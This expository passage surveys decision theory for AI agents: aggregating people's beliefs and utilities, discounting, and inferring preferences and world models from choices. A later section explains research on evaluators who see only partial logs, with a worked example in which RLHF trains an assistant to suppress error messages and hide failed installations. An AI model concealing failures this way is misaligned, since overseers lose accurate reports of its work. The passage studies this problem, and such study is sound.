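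Mongin (2015) calls agreement of this kind spurious in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. His argument applies even if everyone is rational. He holds that a shared preference has no authority by itself, because people might all want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. Its authority could come only from the reasons behind it, which under uncertainty are the people's probabilities and utilities. If those reasons conflict, an observer will find no shared reason to adopt the common preference.

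Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken Harsanyi's condition. They require society to respect unanimous indifference only between lotteries, meaning options for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. If the individuals and society all maximise expected utility in Savage's sense, this condition holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with probability weights that add up to one. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition covers only events whose probabilities people already agree on. The proof starts from an event to which everyone gives probability one half. Everyone is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it, so society must be too, and must therefore also give it probability one half. From this, Gilboa and colleagues show that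 society's probability for any event depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it, and does so linearly.

Alice and Bob's bet on rain is not a lottery in this sense, so the robot is free to split the prize. With equal weights it also gives rain a probability of 0.5. (The theorem allows negative weights, but further conditions exclude them and keep the robot's forecast between 0.1 and 0.9.)

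Averaging has a defect, however. The result can depend on whether the robot averages before or after the forecasts are updated on new evidence. Suppose a barometer falls with probability 0.8 before rain and 0.2 before dry weather. If the robot averages first and then sees the barometer fall, its forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If Alice and Bob update first, they reach 0.97 and 0.31, which average only 0.64. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, mention a remedy by Franz Dietrich, who takes a geometric average instead. With equal weights, this gives 0.8 in either order. Another remedy is to change the weights to 0.74 for Alice and 0.26 for Bob, the probabilities they gave to the barometer falling. The arithmetic average of the updated forecasts is then 0.8 as well, so the rule that Critch and Russell apply to utilities would also keep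 an average of beliefs consistent.

Agreement on probabilities can also be spurious. In a case adapted from Pivato and Tchouante's 2022 talk of the same title, a lost parcel is in the north room with probability 0.49, in the south room with probability 0.49, or in a cupboard with probability 0.02. One colleague has checked the south room and another has checked the north room, and neither has told the other. Each now thinks the parcel has a 96 per cent chance of being in one of the two rooms. They both want the robot to search the rooms instead of the cupboard, and they agree on the only probability that matters to this choice. So the weakened condition requires the robot to search the rooms, and the average of their beliefs also gives the rooms 96 per cent. But between them they have ruled out both rooms, so the parcel must be in the cupboard, and a robot that knows their beliefs well enough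 to average them also knows enough to infer this.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler 2013) takes a different approach, which keeps everyone's preferences but counts an option as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief would make each of them prefer it. The bet on rain fails this test, because the shared belief would have to give rain a probability above 0.6 to satisfy Alice and below 0.4 to satisfy Bob. A trade of Alice's umbrella for Bob's bicycle can pass, because it may rest on a difference in tastes, which can't be mistaken in the way that forecasts can.

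The same issues arise when each person has a set of plausible probabilities instead of one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a result that uses a Pareto principle weakened to avoid spurious unanimity. Under this principle, each of society's probabilities must be a weighted average of probabilities that the individuals consider plausible, which limits how large society's set can be. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a limit on how small the set can be. Under a dual version of the principle, every combination of the individuals' plausible beliefs must contribute to some member of society's set. For example, if Alice and Bob both consider every chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.5 plausible, society can't settle on 0.4 and has to keep the whole range.

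### Imposing the agent's own probabilities

Pitis concedes that Harsanyi's theorem "implicitly assumes" that everyone uses the same objective probabilities. He replies that the robot can make the assumption true by using one set of probabilities, such as its own, to work out what each person ought to prefer. It keeps Alice's utilities but replaces her 0.9 with its own forecast. If that forecast is 0.5, the bet is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob, and both ought to prefer the split. Pitis calls such preferences "ideal" and accepts that they may differ from the preferences people express or reveal.

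In support, he cites a follow-up to Critch and Russell's work by Desai and colleagues, who also found that Harsanyi's theorem fails for subjective probabilities. They let the principals in effect bargain over their beliefs. Pitis objects that the outcome is socially suboptimal if the agent has better information than the principals, and concludes that people should try to unify their probabilities. He leaves how to do so for future work.

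A picnic illustrates the objection. Eating indoors is worth 0.6 to both Alice and Bob, and eating outdoors is worth 1 to each if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Alice puts the chance of dry weather at 0.1 and Bob puts it at 0.9, so by their own forecasts eating outdoors has a total expected value of 1, compared with 1.2 for eating indoors. Suppose the robot has good grounds to put the chance of dry weather at 0.95. By its forecast, eating outdoors has a total expected value of 1.9, but a robot that defers to Alice's and Bob's beliefs would still keep them indoors.

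This loss depends on what kind of information the robot has. Suppose it has received a forecast of dry weather from a service that Alice and Bob both consider 95 per cent accurate on wet and dry days alike. Critch and Russell's agent updates each principal's beliefs on what it observes, so Alice's probability of rain falls to 0.32 and Bob's to less than 0.01. Alice's weight becomes 0.14 and Bob's 0.86, because Bob considered a dry forecast much more likely than Alice did. Eating outdoors is now worth about 0.95 and eating indoors 0.6, so the agent chooses the garden and wastes nothing, although Bob now has six times as much weight as Alice. The waste that Pitis describes arises only when the principals would not accept the robot's evidence, or would not draw the same conclusion from it.

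Those are also the cases in which someone has to confirm that the robot's information is better. The robot's own calculation can't do this, since every agent expects its own probabilities to lead to the best decisions. By Alice's and Bob's beliefs, the robot's refusal of the bet is suboptimal. An outsider could compare a thousand of the robot's past weather forecasts with the actual weather, or read the 0.8 in a simulator's code. But there is no such record for the chance that a robot falls down a stairwell, or for the first landing of a new spacecraft. Imposing the robot's probability there would give all the weight to a third opinion in the dispute.

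If a good record exists, the robot can also show it to Alice and Bob. They may then adopt its forecast themselves, in which case the robot doesn't need to impose it. So the case for imposing probabilities is strongest where sound evidence exists but the people affected lack the time or ability to assess it. A designer can expect this to happen often, because a robot may make thousands of small decisions that nobody wants to discuss.

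Even with certified probabilities, it is debatable whether the ideal preferences still belong to Alice and Bob. Mongin's argument partly supports Pitis, because it implies that the robot needn't honour Alice and Bob's shared wish to bet. But Mongin also says that any defensible version of the Pareto principle must treat the observer as "non-creative", meaning that the observer's reasons come only from the individuals' preferences and their reasons for them. The robot would meet this requirement if it averaged Alice's and Bob's forecasts, but not if it used a forecast from elsewhere, however accurate.

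This objection is often unpersuasive. Suppose Alice asks the robot to drive her to the station over a bridge that she doesn't know is closed. She wants to reach the station, so a robot that takes another route serves her preference better than one that obeys. The bet on rain is similar if Alice cares only about the prize. But if she enjoys backing her own judgement against Bob's, she values the bet itself, and the robot's forecast is no reason to call it off.

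To impose a forecast, the robot must also know Alice's utilities separately from her beliefs, and her choices between bets don't separate the two, as the two analysts of the lift found. She may give rain a probability of 0.5 but value the prize nine times as much when it rains, for instance because she is then stuck at home with it. A forecast of 0.5 would match her belief, so she still ought to prefer the bet. A robot that attributed her choice to overconfidence would deny her a bet she has good reason to want.

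Pitis's proposal is therefore sound as a way to define a normative preference, which is how he presents it. A designer who relies on it needs a tested source of probabilities, as well as evidence about utilities that doesn't come from bets alone.

### Events on which almost everyone agrees

As a compromise, Pivato and Tchouante apply Harsanyi's argument only to events to which people with very different beliefs give nearly the same probabilities. In their 2024 paper, they trace the idea of such events to Henri Poincaré in 1912 and to Mark Machina, who named it "almost-objective uncertainty". The idea uses the same mathematics as the spinning wheel with narrow red and black sectors.

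Let x be the fraction of tomorrow during which it rains. Suppose one person expects a wet day, with probability density 2x, and another expects a dry day, with density 2(1 − x). They assign probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 to rain for more than half the day, but their probabilities that a particular decimal digit of x will be even are much closer.

| Event | Person who expects a wet day | Person who expects a dry day |
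|---|---|---|
| x is above one half | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First decimal digit is even | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second decimal digit is even | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Third decimal digit is even | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

Each further digit divides the range of x into thinner alternating strips, and a smooth density hardly changes from one strip to the next. Other groupings of the ten digits can approximate other lotteries. Pivato and Tchouante use groups with limiting probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

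Their Pareto condition concerns preferences in the limit, as the options come to depend on later and later digits. If everyone prefers one such option to another in the limit, the planner must not have the opposite preference. Under some technical assumptions, and provided there is at least one pair of lotteries that everyone ranks in the same strict order, this condition holds if and only if the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights. The proof works because the value of an option in the limit depends only on the limiting probabilities and not on people's beliefs, so Harsanyi's argument applies to preferences in the limit.

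The theorem also covers people who judge options by their worst case, like the maxmin agent. Under the full Pareto condition, the preferences of people who differ in their attitudes to unknown odds generally can't be combined, even if we ignore their other differences. Private information isn't much of a problem either. Someone who has learned that it will rain for more than half the day still thinks the third digit is about as likely to be even as odd, whereas the colleagues with the parcel agreed only because of what each didn't know.

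The condition does not restrict the planner's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante consider this an advantage. They regard choosing social utilities as an ethical problem and choosing social beliefs as an epistemic one, and see no reason for a single theorem to solve both. They handle beliefs with a separate condition, which applies only to options with the same two possible outcomes, one of which everybody prefers. If the planner and every individual each assign a single probability to each event, this condition makes the planner's probabilities a weighted average of the individuals'. A designer can adopt either condition without the other.

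This separation suits Pitis's proposal because the robot could take its weights from preferences that people really share about nearly objective lotteries, and its probabilities from whatever source has the best record. With equal weights, it would split the prize without a forecast, since the split is better for every p. It would still need a forecast for the picnic, and the theorem doesn't help to choose one.

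The method requires smooth beliefs, without probability concentrated on particular values. Bob's beliefs about x are not smooth, because he gives a probability of 0.9 to no rain at all. If it doesn't rain, every digit of x is 0, so he gives a probability of at least 0.9 to the third digit being even. The robot would have to use some other quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, over which Bob's beliefs are spread more evenly. Since nobody ever faces an endless sequence of options, the limiting preferences are themselves normative, although a lottery on the third or fourth digit would be close enough for most purposes.

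### Is there an objective time preference?

Pitis asks a parallel question about time. He proves that a robot can't in general combine the preferences of people with different discount factors while satisfying all his axioms. He notes that an "objective" time preference, if there were one, would remove the difficulty, because the robot could impose it on everyone, just as it imposes its probabilities. He leaves this question open too.

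Disagreeing about probabilities is less like disagreeing about discount factors than it seems. Alice and Bob will find out tomorrow whether it rained, and over many days the evidence will favour one forecaster over the other. Suppose instead that they agree about every probability, but Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. A reward of 1 in ten steps is then worth 0.35 to Alice and 0.001 to Bob. Nothing that happens in those ten steps could show that either was mistaken, and no theorem implies that their discount factors will converge as they observe more.

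Part of a discount factor may be a forecast. Bob might use 0.5 because he thinks there is an even chance at each step that the robot will break down and deliver nothing more. If service records show that the chance is 10 per cent, he should change his factor to 0.9, and a robot with access to the records has the same grounds for correcting him as it had with the weather. But if Bob just cares less about what happens later, the records are irrelevant. Someone might still argue on moral grounds that a benefit matters equally whenever it comes, but that is a claim about what Bob should value, and better information about the world can't establish it.

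## Can the preferences the theory needs be shown in actual choices?

To combine Alice's and Bob's preferences, or to correct the beliefs behind them, we first have to find out what those preferences are. The natural evidence is what people and machines choose. But Pitis's axioms also cover preferences between prospects that begin in different states, and he acknowledges that no agent in his model ever chooses between those. For example, a robot on the first floor can choose which program to run there, but not to be on the second floor instead.

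### The designer behind the veil

Pitis addresses this gap with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment from Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Behind the veil, the agent chooses before it knows where it will start. He considers the veil only partly imaginary, because the agent gets its preferences from a designer who faces a similar choice. The designer can't set the state of the outside world but can give the agent any internal state, including any beliefs about its own past. A designer who isn't sure which hardware settings correspond to which histories also shares some of the agent's ignorance.

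If the courier that wants the lift after climbing the stairs twice is a robot, its designer could load the memory of two climbs before its first delivery. That decision reveals a preference between two starting points that the robot itself could never choose between. In a simulator, the designer can also pick the starting square. The owner of a real robot can decide which floor to park it on overnight, although this choice also reflects the effort of getting it there. But nobody has to decide whether a robot should start halfway down a stairwell or inside a jammed lift, so the comparison between such states remains imaginary.

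Pitis describes his construction as slightly less hypothetical than earlier work in economics, which attached lotteries to arbitrary streams of outcomes. He also concedes that there is no obvious way to express preferences over abstract prospects empirically. An inspector who receives a finished robot without its designer can infer its preferences only from its choices, and we can work out exactly how much about its preferences those choices leave undetermined.

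### What choices from a single state leave open

Suppose the inspector can observe every choice between prospects with the same starting state, including lotteries over them with stated odds. For each state, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then gives a utility function whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Without comparisons between states, the inspector can choose a different zero and unit for each one. So if U describes the robot's choices, then so does

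W(s, Π) = c(s) + b(s)U(s, Π),

for any numbers c(s) and any positive numbers b(s).

Assume for now that transitions are certain, so that action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. Pitis's recursion is then U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)U(s′, Π). If we rewrite it in terms of W, it keeps its form, but the discount and the reward change to

Γ(s, a) b(s)/b(s′) and c(s) + b(s)R(s, a) − [Γ(s, a) b(s)/b(s′)] c(s′).

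For example, if the original discount is 0.9 and the inspector sets b(s) = 1 and b(s′) = 2, the new discount is 0.45. Two inspectors using these different discounts would disagree about whether the robot is patient, and no choice between prospects with a common start could show which of them was right.

Closed loops limit this freedom. Suppose the robot goes from its dock to the door and back, with a discount of 0.9 on each leg. If the second inspector doubles the scale at the door, the discount becomes 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 on the way out and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the way back. The product is 0.81 in both descriptions. Each b(s) appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the factors cancel around any loop. Without the veil, a single discount above 1, like the 1.8 here, may just result from the choice of scales, but a total discount above 1 around a loop can't.

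The shortest loop is a step that leaves the agent in the same state, such as a step along one of the paths in Pitis's cliff example. On the high path, taking one more step before jumping twice is worth 60, halfway between the 70 for jumping twice immediately and the 50 for never jumping. The agent is indifferent between taking the extra step and a lottery with a 0.5 chance of jumping twice immediately and a 0.5 chance of never jumping. The chance of jumping immediately is the discount for the step. In the corresponding lottery on the middle path, that chance is 0.875, so the discount is too. All these comparisons start from the path the agent is on, so Pitis's case against a fixed discount doesn't depend on the veil.

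This gives a test of the fixed discount that reinforcement learning normally uses. If the agent can get from any state to any other, a single discount factor γ fits its choices if and only if every loop of n steps has a total discount of γⁿ.

### How known probabilities tie the scales together

When transitions are uncertain, the inspector has less freedom to rescale values. When the lift stopped at the first floor with probability 0.8, the robot preferred program Π, worth 8 on average, to program Ω, worth 7.2. An inspector who doubled only the second floor's scale would still calculate 8 for Π but would calculate 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2 for Ω, and would wrongly predict that the robot loads Ω.

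A smaller change might not reverse this choice, but it would be detectable with some lottery between programs. All the states that an action can lead to must therefore have the same b, and only their zeros can be chosen freely.

On the grid from the first section, where a robot may slip to either side, these links extend to every square. In the top-left corner, for instance, a robot that drives right may reach the next square, slip down or bump into the edge and stay put, so these three squares share a scale. Similar moves connect all nine ordinary squares. On a perfectly dry floor with reliable wheels, the inspector could choose nine separate scales, subject only to what the loops fix. A slippery floor thus makes the robot's preferences easier to measure, provided that the inspector knows how slippery it is. (An inspector who must also infer the probabilities can trade them off against the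 scales, as the two analysts of the lift did.)

Even where the links extend to every state, the inspector can't tell whether the robot is better off in one state than in another. This doesn't affect what the robot should do in the current environment, but it can matter if the environment changes. With R = 1 and Γ = 0.5, riding the lift and then running the better program on each floor was worth 7 at p = 0.8 and 7.5 at p = 0.7. If another inspector subtracts 100 from every second-floor utility, this inspector must raise R to 11 to keep all the robot's choices the same at p = 0.8. Riding is then still worth 11 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80) = 7. But after a repair that changes p to 0.7, riding is worth only 11 + 0.5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 80) = 2.5 by the second description. If the stairs are worth 7.25, the first inspector now recommends the lift and the second recommends the stairs. Both descriptions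 fit the robot's earlier choices perfectly, so deciding which inspector is right requires the comparison between floors that the veil was meant to supply.

### Why Pitis withdraws the veil for combined preferences

In 2023, Pitis found that the veil fails when an agent combines objectives with different time preferences. In his example, an agent can work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals, which gives these values:

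| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. From today's point of view, playing tomorrow adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 from working. But when tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 again and working is worth 0.3, so the agent puts work off for another day. It does this every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

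The impossibility theorem shows that no choice of weights avoids the problem. Suppose Alice and Bob have discount factors γ_A and γ_B, the robot has γ, and all three satisfy Pitis's axioms. By Harsanyi's theorem, the robot's value is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, with the same weights in every state. Now suppose two plans for what happens after the next action are equally good for Alice, while Bob's values for them differ by d. After the action, the robot's values differ by w_B × d. Before the action, Bob's values differ by γ_B × d, so the robot's differ by w_B × γ_B × d. By the robot's recursion, this difference must also equal γ × w_B × d, so γ = γ_B. The same argument with Alice and Bob exchanged gives γ = γ_A.

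Pitis proves that such pairs of plans exist if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Pitis also assumes that people may have any preferences that satisfy the axioms, and that everyone's preferences are given some weight. The theorem applies to both fixed and variable discount factors.

The agent can avoid this problem if its weights depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor. If work and play both start with a weight of 1, their weights after one step are 0.9 and 0.5. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, exactly as the agent expected the day before, so it starts work and keeps working. Pitis proves that this rule satisfies the axioms in general, if the prospects include the history so far. The agent needs to remember only one running number for each objective,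 not the whole history.

But this solution undermines the veil. To compare prospects from two different states, Pitis had imagined an earlier state in which the agent chooses where to start, then used the assumption of Markov preference to drop that state from the history. He can no longer drop it, because the combined preferences depend on history. Without this construction, he sees no reason why differences in value between two starting states should mean anything, or why we should consider lotteries over prospects from both.

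The combined discount factor therefore has no definite value. For the work-and-play agent, one can set it to the larger of the two individual factors, 0.9, or require the weights to add up to 1 after every step. With the second method, if the weights start at one half each, the combined factor is 0.70 for the first step and about 0.76 for the second. The agent makes the same choices either way. This is the same freedom to rescale each state as before, but no loops limit it here, because a growing history never returns to an earlier one. Pitis calls the choice between such methods a normative question and warns against accepting one just because it seems to work.

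He is also uneasy about the consistent agent, because its preferences at the first moment decide everything that follows. It plays once and never again, even if it later comes to enjoy an occasional break. One could treat each moment as a separate person and combine their preferences, but there is no longer a basis for comparing utilities at different times, which this requires. His compromise lets the weights inherited from the past fade gradually. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play, with one setting it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays at every tenth step. Judged by its preferences at the first moment, this is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200. The agent is then slightly dynamically inconsistent, which seems acceptable when its preferences are expected to change.

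### What human evaluators compare

A designer who lacks a reward function can ask people for judgements and train a machine on them. Pitis lists studies in which people judged actions in a given state, whole policies, complete trajectories and parts of trajectories. His objection to ranking policies or trajectories on their own applies to all of these, unless the studies make further assumptions, which they don't always state.

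People also answer inconsistently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual model of this, Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, a person who compares two options picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if its expected utility is higher by 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is higher by 2. A designer who assumes this pattern of mistakes can therefore infer the strength of a preference from how often the person goes against it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory infers it from choices between lotteries with stated odds.

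When the options are trajectories, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result by Skalse and others about evaluators who see everything. If we knew how often the evaluator would prefer each possible trajectory to each other one, we could work out the total reward of every trajectory, up to one constant shared by all of them, which is enough to determine the best policy.

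There is only one constant because an evaluator can compare trajectories that start in different states, such as a recording that begins on the first floor and another that begins on the second. Human evaluators can therefore supply the comparisons that the robot's own choices leave out. But these are judgements about recordings, and the evaluator doesn't bear the consequences of them.

The assumption about mistakes is also a weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people deviate systematically from expected utility, for example when they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Learning these biases from the same data doesn't solve the problem. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out some absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to satisfy their own preferences as little as possible.

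### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study evaluators who see only part of a run and judge it by its expected reward, given what they believe about the rest. In one example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator doesn't know whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never tried it.

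An example with invented figures shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time and is then worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −3, a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. Installing openly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. But if the evaluator thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that an empty log conceals a failure, an empty log looks worth 0.2 × −5 = −1. Suppressing errors then appears worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and training on the evaluator's judgements produces an assistant that hides its failures. If the evaluator put the chance above 60 per cent, installing openly would look better and training would not have this effect.

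Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than an optimal one and makes the evaluator overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. For example, an assistant may fill the log with details that the evaluator would rather not read, because a suspicious evaluator takes silence as a sign that it did nothing. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't optimal, it must have at least one of these faults when we compare it with an optimal policy that looks worse. (The proof assumes that the state determines what the evaluator sees.)

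Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps but may not be enough to determine the evaluator's values. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the comparisons show only that their average value is 6. The evaluator would give the same answers if an open success were worth 0 and a success with errors suppressed were worth 12. A machine trained on those values would assign 3.5 to suppressing errors and −1.5 to installing openly. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those changes in the rewards that average to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for everything the evaluator might see. If no nonzero change meets this condition, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

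The researchers tested four settings with a simulated evaluator. Standard training found the optimal policy in none of them, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicts that the feedback there was ambiguous. This is a proof of concept in very small environments, and in practice nobody has a complete table of an evaluator's beliefs.

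An evaluator who knew the policy and the transition probabilities, and who reasoned perfectly, could give correct feedback without seeing anything, because they could calculate the policy's expected reward. Lang and colleagues call this special case unrealistic, but Pitis's theory requires the same knowledge and reasoning from a person who ranks prospects, which explains why he found such preferences so hard to elicit.

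### Recovering transition probabilities from a capable agent

So far the inspector has needed the transition probabilities to interpret an agent's choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain those probabilities from the choices if the agent's goals are known. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model, and the paper's theorem shows how to derive the model from the policy and the goal.

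The assumptions are that the agent sees the state, that the environment is finite and unchanging, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent accepts goals made up of steps in a given order, such as reaching a certain room and then pressing a button. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

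The inspector gives the robot an either-or goal to find out how often the lift stops at the first floor. The robot must turn left and then ride the lift 100 times with at most k stops at the first floor, or turn right and then ride it 100 times with more than k. If the true probability is 0.8, a capable robot turns right when k = 70 and left when k = 90. The switch at about k = 80 reveals the probability. The inspector only looks at the first turn, and every choice starts from the same state.

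The error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, goals up to depth 101 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.06. If the chance of falling down a stairwell is one in 1,000, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the chance itself. Richens and colleagues note that a capable agent may have learned nothing about such rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals to be met at the next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

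The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth.

The method avoids confusing probabilities with utilities because the inspector sets the goals, and success counts the same however the robot achieves it. If the robot in fact cared twice as much about succeeding after a right turn, it would switch near k = 82 instead of 80, and more rides would make this error smaller. Repetition helps less if the robot's stake grows with each ride. If the value of success doubled with every stop at the first floor, the robot would switch near 89, and adding rides would not shrink the error relative to the total number of rides.

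Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's, which fits beliefs and utilities to an agent's preferences without showing that the agent has learned anything true. They recover true probabilities because they assume that the agent actually does well. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model of the environment, the same procedure recovers that model. The procedure could then settle the dispute between the two analysts of the lift, if the robot relies on the same predictions when it pursues its own goals.

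Other papers weaken the assumption that the agent is good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers sets of goals for which the best possible success rate depends on a single transition, so competence at those goals gives a guarantee about that transition alone. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a family of either-or goals, and allows it to choose at random.

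### Two results about hidden states

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must know if part of the state is hidden. Two papers from 2026 address this and at first seem to contradict each other. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the transition probabilities can still be recovered, even if all states look the same to the agent. Nayebi writes that, without additional structure, good performance doesn't imply that the hidden transition probabilities can be recovered.

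The difference lies in the goals, which Cifuentes states in terms of the true states and Nayebi states as bets on what the agent will observe. Suppose the lift opens onto one of two storerooms that the robot can't tell apart, now or later, and that it stops at the first storeroom with probability 0.8. With Cifuentes's goals, the inspector can ask for at most k visits to the first storeroom in 100 rides, or for more than k. The robot never finds out whether it succeeded, but to succeed nearly as often as possible, it has to make the right first turn, so its choices reveal the 0.8. In the proof, the agent then moves at random until it has made enough attempts. None of Nayebi's bets depends on the 0.8, because every observation is as likely with one storeroom as with the other.

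Cifuentes grants that even an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying environment if its goals concern only observations. The two papers therefore agree wherever they consider the same goals, and Nayebi accordingly describes Cifuentes's result as one about fully observed goals.

Cifuentes's theorem is harder to apply than it looks. Someone who can see the true states, as the designer could see behind the tiger's doors, has to check that the agent is competent. The robot can't have learned the 0.8 from its own observations, so the figure must have come from its program or from feedback by someone who could tell the storerooms apart. Wandering at random is optimal only because the goals set no deadline, and Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if the agent also had to be quick. For agents that may choose at random, the theorem also requires δ to be below one half, since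 an agent that only has to do half as well as possible can decide every first turn by tossing a coin.

Nayebi shows that an agent's performance can reveal something about its memory. In the tiger problem, an agent whose first signal comes from the right should expect the next one from the right too, with probability 0.745. After three signals from the left and then one from the right, it should expect the next one from the left, with probability 0.83. An agent that remembers only the latest signal bets the same way in both cases, so it must do badly in at least one of them. Nayebi proves a general lower bound on this loss, so an agent that performs well has to remember enough to tell the two cases apart.

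Even the best bets reveal only which outcome the agent considers more likely. If the microphone were right 65 per cent of the time instead of 85, the agent would still bet on a second signal from the same side, although its probability would be 0.545 instead of 0.745. To measure the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the signal and a lottery with a stated chance of winning. Suppose the inspector offers ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent with the better microphone prefers betting on the signal to seven of them, and an agent with the worse one prefers it to five, which gives estimates of 0.7 and 0.5. For an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error with ten lotteries is at most 0.05. Using more lotteries can reduce this error, but the agent must accept the stated odds of every one.
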